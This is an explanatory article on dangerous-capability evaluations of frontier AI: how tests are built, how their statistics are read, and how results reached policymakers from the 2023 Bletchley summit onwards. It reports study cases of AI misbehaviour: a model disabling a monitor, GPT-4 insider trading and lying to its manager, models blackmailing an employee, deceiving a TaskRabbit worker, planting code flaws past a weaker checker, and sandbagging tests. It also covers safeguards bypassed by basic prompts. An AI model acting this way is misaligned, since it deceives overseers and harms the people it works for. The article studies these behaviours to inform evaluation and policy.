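# Dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models and their use in policy and international cooperation

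## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and how governments get the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies and governments run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nobody designs a model's abilities one by one. They come out of training, so the model has to be tested afterwards to find out what they are. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add in *Declare and Justify* that testing sometimes fails to reveal them.

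Dangerous-capability evaluation is a young practice. When *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) appeared, evaluators largely chose an undesirable behaviour and probed for it with improvised methods such as red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes capability evaluations as "almost ubiquitous" but very uneven in rigour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that their results now guide decisions to add protections, restrict access or delay a release, but warns that a capability result cannot by itself express a risk.

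A model can have a capability without being inclined to use it. Researchers separately study a model's propensity, which is how likely it is to use a capability harmfully, by giving it chances to misbehave and watching what it does. An obedient model can still help a malicious user do great damage, and a model that disobeys may be too weak to do serious harm. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), showing that a system can complete a task is little help in predicting when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

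Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as refusals, filters on requests and restricted access. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes "maximal capability" evaluations, which developers run before adding safeguards, from safeguard evaluations, which they run afterwards. The distinction matters most when a model refuses to answer. If a model declines every question about nerve agents, its refusals are evidence about its safeguards but don't show how much it could help with the chemistry without them. Someone who stole the model's parameters could use whatever capability it has, as could anyone else if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it.

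### The 2023 argument for testing

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for building policy on such tests. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research nonprofits. The paper observes that training tends to produce skills that developers neither sought nor foresaw, some of them harmful. A person can misuse such a skill, or the model itself can apply it harmfully because training left it with the wrong aims. To prevent both, a developer has to know what the model can do and what it is inclined to do. The paper therefore proposes a deliberately cautious rule, under which a model counts as highly dangerous if its skills would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars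 in damage. The paper lists nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, deception, help with weapons and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its environment, earn money and run other AI systems.

They then described how developers should use the results. Before a large training run, developers would test smaller predecessors and forecast what the bigger model will do. During the run they would test at intervals, and delay or pause training if a result was worrying enough. Before release, they would use the results in a risk assessment to decide whether to release the model and under what limits. Testing would continue after release, because users find unplanned uses and developers keep updating the model. The results would also inform security, since a model with dangerous skills needs protection against attacks by insiders, outsiders and possibly the model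 itself.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* makes proposals on transparency that are important for governments. Developers would report worrying results to one another and to regulators, share risk assessments before release and publish findings for other scientists. They would also stage "educational demonstrations" to show policymakers and the public what a model can do. The paper calls for some tests that need little technical understanding, so that they can create common knowledge of the risks. It also recommends that policymakers set up a formal reporting process, require external audits of highly capable models and write evaluations into the rules for deployment.

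A test that finds skills sufficient for extreme harm gives a fairly direct reason for caution, but a test that finds none gives very little reason to think the model is safe. The paper explains why. Nobody can list every route to disaster in advance, and a model may later gain tools that did not exist when it was tested. Researchers can also be slow to discover what a model can do. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before they noticed that it performed significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. The paper calls evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and it lists overtrust in the results among the dangers of evaluation.

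### From threat scenario to report

Google DeepMind's tests of its early Gemini models are an example of how an evaluation runs. Mary Phuong and more than twenty colleagues published them in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). In a July 2024 talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong described the programme and openly discussed its gaps.

An evaluation begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might do what harm and how. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers usually write these scenarios with domain experts, drawing on historical cases and projections of what models will be able to do. Google DeepMind was working with seven scenarios when Phuong spoke. They covered cyberattacks, help with biological threats for amateurs and for experts, models acting beyond human control, and the acceleration of AI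 research.

Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital network, so they build substitute tasks. For cyberattack, Phuong's team used three collections of capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises with checkable answers, devised mainly for entertainment and training. A cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole multi-step operation, comes closer to a real attack. To test persuasion, the team had models talk to human participants and try to win their trust or persuade them to act against their own interest. The self-proliferation tasks included building a product that people would pay for. In a test of self-reasoning, the model had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked swear words, so it could succeed only by noticing and disabling the monitor.

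The testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, using prompts, tools, extra training and computing effort. This is called elicitation, and it can affect scores more than the difference between one model and the next. Phuong reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra by two or three months, scored 20% higher on most benchmarks and 10% higher on some persuasion measures. A deliberate effort at elicitation then raised scores by roughly another 30% within a few weeks. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, advises in its elicitation guidelines that evaluators use the best-performing version of the model and its surrounding software. It also advises them to check that the model is not noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic things such as following instructions and using its tools properly. If it is, something is probably wrong with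 the set-up.

Interpreting a score also requires a human baseline, a record of how people do on the same task. The comparison depends on budget. METR (2026), in a note on metrics of model ability, treats the agent's and the human's scores as functions of budget, measured in money, tokens (the units of text a model processes) or time. The two curves may cross, so an agent could be ahead of a professional after ten dollars' worth of work and well behind after ten thousand.

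Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because the model either finds the hidden string or doesn't. Persuasion is harder to score, and Phuong's team asked the human subjects for their judgement. The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which it has said in advance that it will act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts thresholds in nine of the twelve safety policies that companies had published by December 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and intended its evaluations to give warning some time before a model reached one. The evaluations could not do this in 2024. Phuong said that the link between tests and threat scenarios was "very rough" and that the evaluations lacked tasks difficult enough to inform a decision to act. Even if a model had solved every task,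 nobody could have concluded that it had reached a critical level. There was little time to fix this, because forecasters whom the company had consulted in late 2023 expected models to reach some of the critical levels in 2025 or 2027.

Google DeepMind has since revised its framework several times. Version 3.1, which the company dates to April 17, 2026, adds "tracked capability levels", which trigger assessment and mitigation before a model nears a critical level, according to a commentary on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The last step is a report, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a single model across the company's risk domains of weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory treatment of misalignment.

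### How much help a failing model needs

Knowing only that a model failed a task doesn't help predict whether the next model will fail too. Phuong's team therefore tried to measure partial progress by how much help a model needed to complete a task. They hoped this number would change smoothly over time, so that the developer could predict when a model would reach a threshold.

One method for estimating a model's chance of completing a task splits the task into milestones. Testers start the model at the beginning of each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measure its success rate there, and multiply the rates together. A model that passes each of four milestones half the time gets an estimate of 1 in 16 for the whole task. In another method, a human expert helps the model. At each step the model proposes several continuations, the testers rank them by the probability the model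 gives them, and the expert picks the first one that looks like progress. Picking the continuation in position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first position, about 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. A total of *b* bits gives an estimated success probability of 2⁻ᵇ. If the expert picks positions 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3 over five steps, the help totals about 9.2 bits and the estimate is 1 in 576.

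Both methods tend to underestimate what a model can do, which is the wrong direction for a test of danger because it makes the model look safer than it is. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared the estimates with actual success rates over 100 full runs per task. When they counted a run as a success only if the model hit each milestone in the prescribed order, the milestone estimates held up well. When they counted any run that ended in the right answer, the true rate fell outside the milestone method's error bars on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because models had found routes that the milestones left out. The expert method did worse, with estimates that bore little relation to the true rates. Its formula counts one bit of help at each step, even when the expert chooses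 the model's own top-ranked continuation, so a model that needs no correction over twenty steps gets an estimated chance of success of about one in a million.

### What ten failures prove

Suppose a model attempts a harmful task ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, ten straight failures have probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Set that equal to 5%, the usual tolerance for error, and solve for *p*:

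p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails a task ten times in ten tries, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 26%. A model with a 26% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten tries, and an attacker can usually try more than ten times. The upper bound falls to 3% after 100 straight failures, and it takes 299 to bring it below 1%.

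The same thing happens in ordinary testing of small coding agents. In the experiments of *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), one agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions then attempted those 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once. The paper does not credit the modifications for these successes, which is sensible because a task with a one-in-ten success rate would go unsolved through eight runs 43% of the time.

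Dividing a task into milestones lets a tester draw a stronger conclusion from few runs, but it requires more assumptions. One of the DeepMind tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every one. From those forty failures per model, Phuong's team derived an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete trial succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same results to assess the risk over a whole campaign of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the forty failures support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the risk of completing the task is below 1% for up to 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only ten attempts.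 The test runs don't show which case applies, because that depends on what the attacker's situation allows, which the test didn't examine.

This arithmetic accounts only for chance, and it holds only for the model as the testers ran it, with their prompt, tools, computing budget and grader. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes explicit that a success probability belongs to one particular configuration of an agent. An attacker who finds a better prompt is in effect using a different agent, which may do better on the same task, so the 26% does not apply to it. A thousand failures with a poor prompt would lower the statistical bound to 0.3%, but the attacker's success rate would still be unknown. A model that recognises a test may also hold back on purpose. In its Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation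 as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

### Kinds of evidence and the question of marginal risk

Some of the results that reach officials come from question benchmarks rather than from agents working on tasks. A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and it is the cheapest kind of evidence to produce. Anyone can rerun it and compare models on it, which makes it useful for a quick screen. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that its developer has already judged safe, the Frontier Model Forum treats that as reason to think the new one is safe too. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because growing a virus, for example, takes more than knowing the textbook answers about it. Once most models score near the top, the benchmark also no longer distinguishes between them.

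Agent tasks come closer to real-world use because the model has to carry out the task, not just describe it. A success proves that the model can do the task in the test set-up, but not that it could do so against defenders, on a system that hasn't been simplified for the test, or often enough for a criminal to rely on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they do reliably in real work.

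One genuine demonstration disproves the claim that models cannot do something, without any statistics, and a minister can understand it in five minutes. But how vivid a demonstration is has little to do with how much it proves. The audience sees only the attempt that worked, and without knowing how many others failed, it can't tell whether the model can do the task reliably or succeeded by luck.

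Only a controlled trial with human participants measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the means they already have. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or existing tools, such as web search, and compare the groups' results. Such trials are slow and expensive, and participants carry out safe substitutes for the dangerous steps. The choice of substitute can determine the result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares two studies. In one, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol. The other, a 153-person laboratory trial, found no significant effect on completing the work, which does not rule out a modest effect.

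The comparison group in such a trial reflects the concept of marginal risk, which is used throughout the field and means the risk a model adds to the means an attacker already has. CSIS compares each actor to someone partway up a ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone with no centrifuges or uranium, but it may do more for a state that has both and lacks experience. On this view, a test should specify the actor, what the actor already has, the obstacle the model removes, and the obstacles that remain.

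Estimates of marginal risk depend on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, in the text METR reproduces, refers to assistance beyond the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's refers to a world without generative AI. Fixing the baseline in the past helps to show cumulative risk. If each model were compared only with last year's, every release could pass as a small step even as the total risk grew. But a fixed baseline becomes less accurate as the tools available to attackers improve. An official deciding whether to restrict a particular model, when a comparable one is already free to download, needs a comparison with what attackers have today. Both comparisons are legitimate, and people who disagree about marginal risk have often chosen different ones.

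### Who runs the tests, and how officials learn the results

Developers do most of the testing. They know the model best and have full access to it, and Shevlane and colleagues thought there was no substitute for that. But developers also have a product to sell, and independent organisations provide a check on them. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model for self-proliferation before their wide release. Government institutes are the newest kind of tester. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US government's testing centre, best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before public release (pre-deployment testing), partly with benchmarks that outside researchers built. Outsiders' access to models varies widely, and Open Philanthropy, a large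 American grant-maker, expected in early 2025 that tightening security would make access even harder.

Officials learn the results by several routes. The most open is the published report, but as long as publication is voluntary, companies can delay or withhold it. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had still not released the model's safety report, and that critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit.

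The usual alternative is a confidential briefing, and there are better reasons for it than convenience. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists several ways openness can do harm. A hostile government may learn from a result that a new kind of attack is possible. Test questions can be used as training data for the skill they measure. Elicitation methods would save an attacker the weeks that experts spent developing them, and rival companies may hurry their own releases once they learn what a competitor has. For reports between developers, the paper suggests disclosing only that a model has passed some high threshold, with details to follow at deployment. But secrecy prevents anyone outside the briefing from checking the elicitation, the baseline or the number of attempts.

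The third route is a legal requirement to file information with the government or publish it. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a framework that sets out how they define and assess their capability thresholds. Under such a requirement, disclosure no longer depends on developers' willingness, but officials can still conclude only as much as the quality of the underlying tests allows.

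### Whether the tests can bear the weight

The most serious complaint about this arrangement concerns the quality of the evaluations. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a call for research proposals by saying that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It was referring to the spread of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specific step, such as a pause, once a model crosses a threshold. These promises appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, because nobody has to act until the evidence comes in. The tests then have to settle that disagreement. Open Philanthropy objected that existing benchmarks could at best rule out serious risks. Few were hard or realistic enough for a high score to be compelling evidence that a model could do serious harm. Researchers also had little idea how much later improvements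 in prompting and tools would raise a score. More than a year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes learning about real-world capabilities from laboratory tests as persistently challenging.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept most of this, but argue that concluding "the model is safe to release" from "the model failed our tests" always requires assumptions that usually go unstated. Testers must assume that they have thought of every relevant route to harm, that no model could carry out the real task while failing the stand-in, and that the elicitation was good enough. To forecast the next model, they must also assume that warning signs will appear early enough before the dangerous ability for someone to catch them and stop. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to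 list and justify these assumptions, that outside experts review the justifications, and that development of high-risk systems halt where the case is inadequate.

Some of the assumptions can be checked. An outside team can spend a month trying to beat the developer's elicitation, and if it succeeds easily, the original claim was wrong. Researchers can also look for a model that fails the stand-in task but succeeds at the real one. Developers have moved a little in this direction. METR found commitments to thorough elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art.

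But the proposal does not improve the tests, and it acknowledges that many of the assumptions could not be justified. According to the proposal, a justification may be possible for misuse by people if testers get more access than the public, such as versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further. For models that act on their own, the proposal finds no current way to show that testers have elicited everything the model can do, or that the model could not find a route to harm that no human had considered. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore have halted high-risk development in 2024. A government that wants the declarations without the halt has to decide which unproven assumptions to accept, and no test result can settle that for it.

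## Demonstrations at the 2023 Bletchley summit and the international reports that followed

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The summit opened with demonstrations that the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside the UK's technology ministry, had prepared with outside partners. In a progress report two days earlier, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had announced ten-minute presentations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. It hoped they would raise awareness of the risks, and of the need for coordinated action, before companies built more capable systems.

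### What the delegates saw

The best-known demonstration came from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. Its researchers simulated an investment firm in text and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, manage the portfolio. The model could make trades and send emails, and it had a private notepad for its reasoning. The researchers told it that insider trading is illegal. A fictional employee then warned that the firm might go bankrupt, and a colleague passed on a tip about a coming merger. According to the AI Safety Institute (2024), which took over the Taskforce's work, the model bought the shares 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had received inside information, it often lied, after reasoning in the notepad that it was better not to admit to insider trading.

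Two other partners contributed to the same session. METR showed an agent whose only instruction was to steal a volunteer student's login details. In one run the agent researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to supervise untrusted models, had a strong model write code with deliberate security flaws and a weaker model check it. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time.

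The session on society included a test of career advice. A model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told that a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, but 13% of the time when told the parents were less affluent. In the second case, it mostly recommended becoming a historian.

Before the summit, the Taskforce and its partners ran several small studies of misuse. The security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into tasks and had experts judge how well models did each one. The experts concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. But the study had no comparison group of novices working without a model, so it did not measure uplift. On other harmful tasks, models mostly gave users the same information as web search. Models could sometimes coach a user through a problem, but they were wrong so often that they might also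 set a novice back. Working with the company Faculty AI, the Taskforce got past models' safeguards immediately using basic prompts. It also gave a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

Apollo Research presented its work to leaders from government, civil society and AI companies, according to its *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023). Civil society had few seats, however. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank noted that most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. The AI Safety Institute wrote afterwards that the purpose of the demonstrations was "not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience the state of the field.

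### What the governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also promised to work on "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks". This wording makes shared understanding a task for the future, but a week later British ministers told members in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the Declaration had already "agreed an initial, mutual understanding" of frontier AI and its risks.

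The Declaration assigns developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing those systems, and encourages developers to be open about their plans. It does not require anyone to run tests, and it sets no threshold at which a government or company must act.

A smaller group went further the next day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union joined the leading Western AI companies in recognising the need to assess new models rigorously before and after release. The governments planned to build up their own testing capacity and, where they could do so securely, to share results with countries where a model would be in use. China was not in this group, and the text it had signed concerned understanding the risks. The statement from the United States and its partners had some practical content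 on testing, but it consisted of plans and shared ambitions.

### The argument over demonstrations as evidence

A demonstration lets a minister see AI deception instead of having to imagine it from a written warning. In ten minutes with the trading agent, a minister can see the purchase, the reasoning in the notepad and the lie to the manager. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended "educational demonstrations" for this reason a few months before the summit. A simulation also lets people learn from a failure without anyone being harmed. Apollo's agent broke the law in a fictional firm, and Apollo could tell OpenAI about it before anyone had trusted such an agent with real money.

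Some researchers design their experiments with policymakers in mind. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where some of them blackmailed an employee after finding evidence of an affair in the company's email. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point had been to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* stressed that all of this happened in controlled simulations and that the company had not seen evidence of such behaviour in real deployments, though policymakers are more likely to remember the blackmail than this caveat.

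*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes the fullest case against this kind of evidence. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the direct successor of the team that staged the Bletchley demonstrations. They compared research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

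Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in AI research. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. Many experiments also give a model two conflicting goals and treat one of the possible choices as sinister. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert, letting it learn that another is better, and checking whether it wavers in the same way. If it does, the original experiment was alarming because of its cover story.

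These objections explain the trading agent's purchase better than its lie. The purchase could be a case of conflicting instructions, since the model had a duty to the firm and a rule against insider trading, and the researchers added pressure until it put the duty first. The lie is harder to explain this way because nobody asked the model to conceal anything. A sceptic can still reply that GPT-4 was playing a desperate trader and that desperate traders in its training data lie. Whether or not the model was playing a part, its behaviour is a problem for a company that puts it in charge of a portfolio.

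The 70% rate applies only to one situation that the researchers had built. The chance that a trading agent in use would behave like this is 0.7 multiplied by the chance that it ever meets such a situation. That would be 7% if one agent in ten did, and less than one in a million if one in a million did. The experiment did not estimate how many agents would, and Apollo's researchers did not claim that it did. They called their result an "existence proof", as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge. In the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that the team "had to look for it a little bit", which he found somewhat reassuring. He also called the behaviour "more of an accident" than a plot. A count of the scenarios that the team tried and dropped would have given delegates at least a rough idea of how rare the behaviour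 was.

*Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 paper, accepts much of this criticism, including that researchers should separate capability from propensity more clearly. It still treats the staged experiments as signs of genuinely concerning behaviour, and searches public sources for incidents in real use. Combining the two is sensible, because researchers can learn what to look for from demonstrations and then use real incidents to estimate roughly how often it happens.

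Even with better experiments, a demonstration would change a viewer's mind only if it addressed their reason for doubt. Someone who thinks that models are too weak to do harm may reconsider after watching one break into a network. But the same demonstration will not persuade someone who expects companies and governments to catch bad behaviour in time, because the demonstrators caught the behaviour they were showing.

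### What the demonstrations changed

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records the main points of each roundtable held that day. The chairs' conclusions are mostly restrained, which suggests that the demonstrations, including one in which a model lied to its boss, had not alarmed delegates out of proportion to the evidence. The group on misuse thought that GPT-4 and similar models made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors. The group on loss of control found current systems "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk, and noted that they generally failed when asked to plan over time, as METR's phishing agent had. The same group saw too little evidence to rule out an existential risk from future systems, and mentioned a pause in some development as a possible measure.

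Critics at the time more often complained that the summit's focus on frontier models drew officials' attention away from discrimination and faulty automated decisions that were already hurting people. Frank reports that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for the patient. The demonstration of biased career advice addressed such harms, but it received far less attention than the demonstration of the trading agent.

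Later evidence has supported the direction of the 2023 warnings. The microbiology scores suggested that later models would know much more about dangerous biology, and in May 2026 the second Singapore Consensus reported that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical misuse. It also reported that people could consistently get around the safeguards on such models, and that developers had begun to use AI to oversee AI internally, an arrangement Redwood had tested on a small scale. The 2023 studies were still not rigorous, and the microbiology scores came from a short list of questions that happened to indicate the right trend.

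It is much harder to show that the demonstrations changed policy. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as the body's chair, Hogarth (2024) wrote that the demonstrations and a government discussion paper led nine leading companies to agree to let governments test their next models, and led the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to turn the Taskforce into a permanent institute. The second claim cannot be right, because Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the demonstrations. The first is doubtful too, because several large companies had already promised in June to give the Taskforce early access to their models.

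The Declaration is no better evidence of the demonstrations' influence. The UK published it on the day of the demonstrations, after ministers and officials had engaged with more than thirty countries, so negotiators must have settled the text beforehand. In a statement to Parliament, the British government described attendees as "informed by demonstrations", but this is the host's own account and does not measure what they believed when they arrived. The demonstrations may have had a different effect by showing that a government could assemble a competent technical team. Even Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of warnings about catastrophe, welcomed the institute because he hoped for "hard data" in a field he considered full of speculation.

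Before the summit, the UK government published an overview of safety practices for frontier developers and asked companies to publish their own safety policies by a set date. Seven companies did so, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. This outcome has a clearer cause than the others because the companies were responding to a direct government request rather than to a demonstration.

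Demonstrations for policymakers spread after the summit. Apollo Research's *Our Work Advancing Scientific Understanding To Foster An Effective International Evaluation Ecosystem* (2024) reports that by March 2024 Apollo staff had demonstrated their findings on deception during a visit to the United States that included meetings with government officials. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes how CivAI, an American nonprofit, has shown federal standards staff and state lawmakers what AI can do. In April 2026, researchers gave members of the US House a closed-door demonstration of models without safeguards, which the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) presents as a look inside "the adversary's playbook". Two and a half years earlier, the British team had reported how easily users could remove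 safeguards. A ten-minute demonstration informs only the people who attend, and many of them soon leave office. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, later became a demonstration on a larger scale than any summit could have staged.

### From shared concern to thresholds

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most were American or European, but they also included Samsung and Naver of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

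The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and judge when a model had reached them. Companies promised to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", which allowed them to use none. The frameworks were due by the next summit, with no penalty for missing the deadline. Still, the commitments gave dangerous-capability evaluations a definite role, since a test result could now commit a company to stopping.

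Governments made a parallel agreement at Seoul, where 28 international partners, by the UK AISI's count, agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without adequate protection. The ministers' examples included giving real help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this statement. The ministers planned to work out shared thresholds with companies and others before the following summit, but produced no common numerical thresholds.

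France hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and used it to announce large investments. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes discussion of risk as having been "excised". Participants presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city and discussed the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. Governments' interest in the evidence had fallen in the fifteen months since Bletchley even though the evidence had grown, which does not fit the theory that better demonstrations steadily build political will.

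### How test results become common ground

The Bletchley summit's most lasting result was probably the "State of the Science" report, which Britain proposed and delegates welcomed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. The UK AISI, which provided the secretariat, described the report's aim as a shared international baseline for understanding AI safety.

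Independent researchers draft the text from published work, and an advisory panel comments on it. For the interim report, the panel consisted of nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, according to the UK government. The writers have the final say on the content, so governments support the process without approving each sentence. By contrast, government delegates approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. The AI report can therefore be finished faster and be blunter, but no government has to act on its findings or even say that it agrees with them.

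Test results need a good deal of work before they can go into an international report. One company tests its model with its own biology questions and threshold, while another uses a different test and a different definition of serious help, so their results cannot be averaged. Writers can instead look for a conclusion that holds despite these differences. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, for example, finds that several developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. This finding doesn't depend on any single test being right, so a reader who distrusts each company's methods can still accept that several companies can no longer give that reassurance. It is imprecise, however, because companies do not all mean the same thing by "high".

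The International AI Safety Report notes where experts disagree. The 2025 edition found broad agreement that existing AI could not cause a loss of human control, but experts were divided about the next several years. Some considered such an outcome implausible, some considered it likely, and others judged it unlikely but grave enough to deserve attention. It is useful for officials to know about this disagreement, but a government can misuse it by citing only the experts who support its preference to act or not.

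The field also moves too fast for an annual report, so Bengio's team added shorter updates. The second, published in November 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025), found that techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs had improved, but that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. The full 2026 edition, published in February, warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The United States declined to back this edition, as Time reported that month. China and the United Kingdom continued to support it. The Singapore Consensus says that 33 governments backed the report in 2025 and 29 national governments did in 2026, though the first figure seems to include international organisations.

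The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several government institutes. A planning committee wrote a draft, which participants commented on over several rounds. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists the research its contributors consider most urgent, sorted into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Contributors took part as individuals, so a Chinese or American scientist's signature doesn't commit either country to anything. This may be why so many people signed.

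The second edition, from a meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries, added a fourth group of priorities on helping society withstand AI failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Both editions identify areas where rivals could cooperate. But they handle disagreement differently from Bengio's report. The writers looked for broad consensus and left policy out of scope, so readers see little of what the experts dispute. Policy is harder to agree on, since experts who want better tests of biological capability may still disagree about what a government should do when a model does well on one.

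### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's team called the difficulty governments face in using this material the "evidence dilemma". According to the 2025 edition, AI may advance in sudden leaps while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may find society unprepared or mitigation no longer possible. Better science makes both mistakes less likely, but it takes time, and a government that waits for it risks acting too late.

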